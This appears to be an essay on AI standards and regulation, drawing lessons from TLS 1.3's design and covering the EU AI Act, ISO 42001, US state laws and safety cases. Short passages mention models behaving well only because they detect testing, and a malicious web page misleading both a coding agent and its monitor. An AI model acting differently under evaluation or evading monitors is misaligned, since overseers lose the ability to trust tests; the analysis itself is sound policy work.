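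*An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) describes the process behind TLS 1.2 and earlier versions as a cycle of design, release, break and patch. In 2006, the designers of TLS 1.1 knowingly left a small difference in how long a server took to process certain messages, because they believed nobody could exploit it. Researchers exploited it in 2013, and the lasting repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS. In February 2015, a month before the IETF deprecated the RC4 cipher, about three quarters of some 150,000 surveyed websites still allowed it, although researchers had known for more than 15 years that it was weak. Van der Merwe writes that the TLS community seemed to need a working attack before it would deal with a potential weakness.

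The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014 and, unlike with earlier versions, invited researchers to look for flaws before release. Much of the seventh of its 28 drafts came from OPTLS, a simple protocol that two cryptographers, Krawczyk and Wee, had published with a security analysis. They had assumed that each server would have a certificate for a particular kind of long-term key. Few servers have such certificates, so the working group planned to let servers sign those keys with the signing keys they already had. But an attacker who gained access to a server's signing key just once could then have forged a credential and impersonated the server for a long time. Here too, replacing an assumption weakened a guarantee, but people noticed in time. The group restored the guarantee by requiring a fresh signature in every full connection, which made the protocol less efficient.

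*Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016) describes a different flaw. The researchers used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol across any number of simultaneous connections, but they had to guide its proofs with a lot of manual work. They showed that draft 10 met its main security goals. They then added a feature the working group was planning, which let a server ask a user to prove her identity later in a connection, and found an attack.

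Suppose Alice connects to a malicious server run by Charlie, and Charlie connects to her bank. When Alice resumes her connection, Charlie copies random values from one connection to the other so the two records match. He then asks the bank for something that requires proof of identity, and passes the bank's request for that proof on to Alice. She signs a summary of her connection with Charlie. Because this summary is identical for both connections, the bank accepts the signature and treats Charlie as Alice.

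Draft 11 prevented this by adding to the signature a message that differs between the two connections. Somebody had already suggested this change, but the working group hadn't known that security depended on it.

The IETF didn't remove every weakness that researchers found. TLS 1.3 lets a returning visitor send data before the usual exchange of messages, and an attacker can copy that data and send it again. The group kept the feature because Google's faster QUIC protocol had put it under pressure to reduce delays. After an analysis of draft 18 described a harmful way to use such copies, the group added warnings to the specification, so developers who read it at least know what the protocol doesn't protect against.

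Van der Merwe worked on the Tamarin analysis, so she isn't a neutral judge of the process, but *It Takes a Village* (2025) also counts the formal analysis of TLS as a success. Van der Merwe gives much of the credit to better tools. When the IETF released TLS 1.2 in 2008, researchers could analyse only simplified parts of the protocol. The working group also made TLS 1.3 easier to analyse by separating the part that agrees on keys from the part that uses them.

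A browser and a server must use the same version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, to communicate securely, and either can be set to reject unsafe versions. This gives companies a strong reason to adopt a new TLS standard, whereas a chatbot can work well commercially without following any alignment standard. Even so, in February 2018 about 90% of surveyed websites still supported TLS 1.0, a weak version from 1999.

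### What the existing AI documents cover

The best-known American document is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies that follow it are supposed to measure their systems' risks, but they choose their own measurements and decide how much risk to accept. A buyer therefore can't tell how a product behaves from the fact that its supplier uses the framework.

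Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. They check whether the company has a working management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a way to correct problems. The certificate doesn't cover how the company's models behave. Two certified companies could set very different limits for the same risk, and a certified company could release a sycophantic chatbot if its procedures didn't require a test for sycophancy. Certification could still help with the organisational problems that responsible AI staff describe, such as having nobody clearly accountable.

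The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to the work of frontier laboratories. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's eighth commitment, which requires a company to decide who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The company must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

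A rule like this addresses the Superalignment team's complaints about computing power at OpenAI. But the code doesn't put a number on "appropriate", so it's unclear whether 20% of a company's computing power would be enough, or 2%. The Commission's report offers a checklist for assigning responsibilities because it found this part of the commitment needed the most clarification.

### Why the EU's standards are late

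The AI Act also sets duties for *high-risk systems*, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. It states many of these duties in general terms, for example that a system must be appropriately accurate and robust. *Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the technical detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

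The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, an already tight timetable and the bodies' limited resources. The committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, so agreement takes time. Some of the Act's requirements also have no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee had no text to adapt for them.

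In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the most delayed standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote if the result of the public consultation is positive, and will address any comments from the consultation in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster process, which also included a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

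Their concern is reasonable. Cremers and colleagues' attack led to a change in the next TLS draft, before anyone relied on the final protocol. Under the faster European procedure, a reviewer could report an equally serious flaw and the standard could still be published with it. But companies had little time left to prepare, and a standard with known flaws may be more useful to them than no standard.

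EN 18286, the first of the standards for the EU AI Act, appeared in July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. But it covers a company's quality management system, so it concerns how the company works more than how its product behaves. Other standards in the series are meant to cover more of the Act.

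The delay also affected the law itself. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed them and gave late standards and late national authorities as the reasons:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
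| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement may also exempt more systems permanently, because it gives companies more time to put them on the market under the old rules. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant cut-off date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption therefore matters less for AI products that change often.

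Outsiders have also found it difficult to see who is shaping the standards. Someone complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, that JTC 21 doesn't disclose its members, the interests they represent or the minutes of its meetings, and that big technology companies dominate the work. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, and in November 2026 asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

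The IETF, by contrast, discussed TLS 1.3 on a mailing list and published its drafts, so researchers outside the working group could find flaws. Company engineers have knowledge that an AI standards committee needs, and their presence alone doesn't show that they have weakened the standards. Published minutes would help outsiders judge whether they had.

### State laws and a proposed federal override

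The United States has no national law that requires frontier AI companies to meet a safety standard, but California, Illinois and New York have each passed a major law on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Such laws make it easier to hold a company to its own plan, but an auditor with only that plan to work from can't say whether its limits were strict enough.

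A federal law could override much of this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in late 2026. The draft would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin writes that it would have cancelled most of the California, Illinois and New York laws.

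Under the same draft, the federal government could have stopped the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have had to prove that the danger was imminent, explain how the model could cause a catastrophe and show that nothing less restrictive would work. A stop order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

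Wiblin thinks these conditions would make the power nearly unusable. His article is an opinion piece, but the conditions he lists are specific, and the requirement to show an imminent danger would be hard to meet because evidence about AI risks is often uncertain until something has gone wrong. The draft's approach does have some justification. A single national rule would spare companies from conflicting state requirements, and Wiblin himself understands why Anthropic, after its disputes with the Trump administration, wouldn't want to give federal officials broad discretion. He suggests also letting state attorneys general bring cases to the court.

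Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law. According to Wiblin, the company has so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches, but not to let them halt training or deployment. Standards for evaluators could be useful even without that power, because an audit by someone who lacks the skill or independence to find problems gives false reassurance.

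### No agreed measure of alignment

Even a government that wanted a strict alignment standard would struggle to write one. The draft specification of the encryption protocol TLS 1.3 lists eight security properties, including that an attacker who steals a server's long-term key still can't read most earlier communications. Researchers could express such properties mathematically and check whether the protocol had them. No comparable list exists for a chat assistant that should be honest, respect its user's wishes and avoid harm to others in any conversation.

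In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes alignment as a problem of proving absence. A capability test succeeds when a model does something, but a safety test has to support the claim that it will never do something unacceptable. Simple statistics show how demanding this is. If a model fails at random with probability p on each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, n has to be about 3/p:

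| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To prove this by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure. Engineers therefore also analyze the design, which is much harder to do with a neural network. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, arguing that alignment lacks both the long record of failures and the stable conditions needed to set such a number.

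The table is also too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that test questions resemble the questions users will ask. Attackers look for unusual questions. A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) compares testing AI models with testing ordinary software. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 60 branches can produce more than a billion billion paths. A computer checking a million paths a second would need about 36,500 years to check them all. Testers can therefore try only a sample and have to make assumptions about errors in the rest. The same is true of an AI model's answers. *Red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, also isn't a single well-defined procedure, so a standard can't simply require it by name.

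Any certificate for a model would also have to expire when the model is fine-tuned or when its developer makes a major update. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples broke a model's alignment, and even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken it.

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that current methods can improve a product but can't provide the guarantees that policymakers want. Their conclusion is convincing for guarantees about all possible behaviour, but it is a weaker objection to narrower requirements, since people regularly buy medicines and software that nobody has tested in every situation.

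### The case against early standards

If researchers don't yet know how to measure alignment, a standards committee might choose a weak measure, and companies might then build their products around it. Something similar happened with the 80% rule in fairness toolkits. A chatbot standard based on common industry practice in early 2025 might have required good automated test scores and user ratings, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o could have met those requirements.

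The history of TLS supports this worry. In the late 1990s, researchers found an attack on the way TLS formatted certain encrypted messages. A more secure format existed by the time of TLS 1.1 and 1.2, but both versions kept the old one to stay compatible with earlier versions. Their specifications instead included instructions for developers on preventing the attack, but researchers later found new ways around these protections. Servers also kept supporting encryption that had been deliberately weakened to comply with US export restrictions in the 1990s, even after later standards dropped it. Researchers exploited this in two attacks in 2015.

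But the history of TLS also gives a reason to set a standard early. TLS gave researchers around the world one public protocol to attack, and they published dozens of papers on it. Much of what they learned went into TLS 1.3. If every browser company had used its own secret method in the 1990s, researchers would have had a harder time finding the flaws and no single place to fix them. An early alignment standard could be similarly useful even if its first version were poor, provided that outsiders could study it and a committee revised it often. Early mistakes would still harm users, as they did with TLS.

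Standards bodies could start with narrow properties that people already know how to check. For example, they could adopt Redwood Research's test for whether a reward depends on a model's chain of thought, which has a clear procedure and a result that an auditor could reproduce. They could also require safety tests to be rerun on the servers that customers use. Neither check would show that a model is aligned, just as a secure TLS connection doesn't show that a website is legitimate.

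Lawmakers can reduce the risk of locking companies into one method by stating the result they want. Regulation 2026/1744 bans AI systems that readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The European Union lists examples of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but judges adequacy by the state of the art and by whether the safeguards demonstrably work. A company can therefore switch to a better method without waiting for a new law. However, it is also less certain whether it complies, and certainty is one of the main things companies want from a standard.

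### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other high-risk industries use safety cases. A company writing one breaks its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can find the weakest part. A safety case doesn't require a universal measure of alignment, because it covers only a specific system in specific conditions.

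Here is an example with invented numbers. A company claims that its coding agent will rarely damage customers' systems. It divides this into two claims:

1. The agent attempts a damaging action in at most one in 10,000 tasks, based on tests with realistic projects.
2. A separate monitor misses at most 5% of such actions, based on trials in which testers deliberately caused them.

If the two kinds of failure are independent, damage occurs in at most one in 200,000 tasks, or up to 50 incidents a month at 10 million tasks a month. A reviewer would probably first ask whether they are independent. If the same malicious web page could mislead both the agent and the monitor, the monitor might miss nearly every attempt that such a page caused, and there could be as many as 1,000 incidents a month. A single score for the agent wouldn't have revealed this problem. The reviewer could ask for a test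 of that attack, or for a sandbox that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply this approach earlier, during training. Doing so could catch dangers that arise before release, though the evidence at that stage is more limited because the model is still changing.

Safety cases have weaknesses too. The company usually writes its own safety case, so it chooses which dangers to discuss and has an interest in a favourable conclusion. Reviewers need enough access to check the evidence, and errors in training can undermine that evidence. A company might argue that its model's reasoning is easy to monitor, without knowing that its graders had been reading that reasoning during training. Somebody also has to decide whether 50 incidents a month is acceptable. A safety case makes that decision visible, but a regulator would still need a threshold, or at least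 the authority to reject the argument.

Independent checks are rare even in the research that companies would cite as evidence. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that mentioned an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that mention such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Nine of the ten did discuss their remaining risks or uncertainties.

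Navaie proposes a standard for the evidence behind safety claims, with eight principles and a scoring guide. Reviewers would judge how well researchers had documented and checked a claim, not whether an AI system was safe. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scores was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good start, but it doesn't show that papers with high scores lead to safer products. Researchers who follow such rules when others don't may publish later, so Navaie wants journals, funders and laboratories to apply them.
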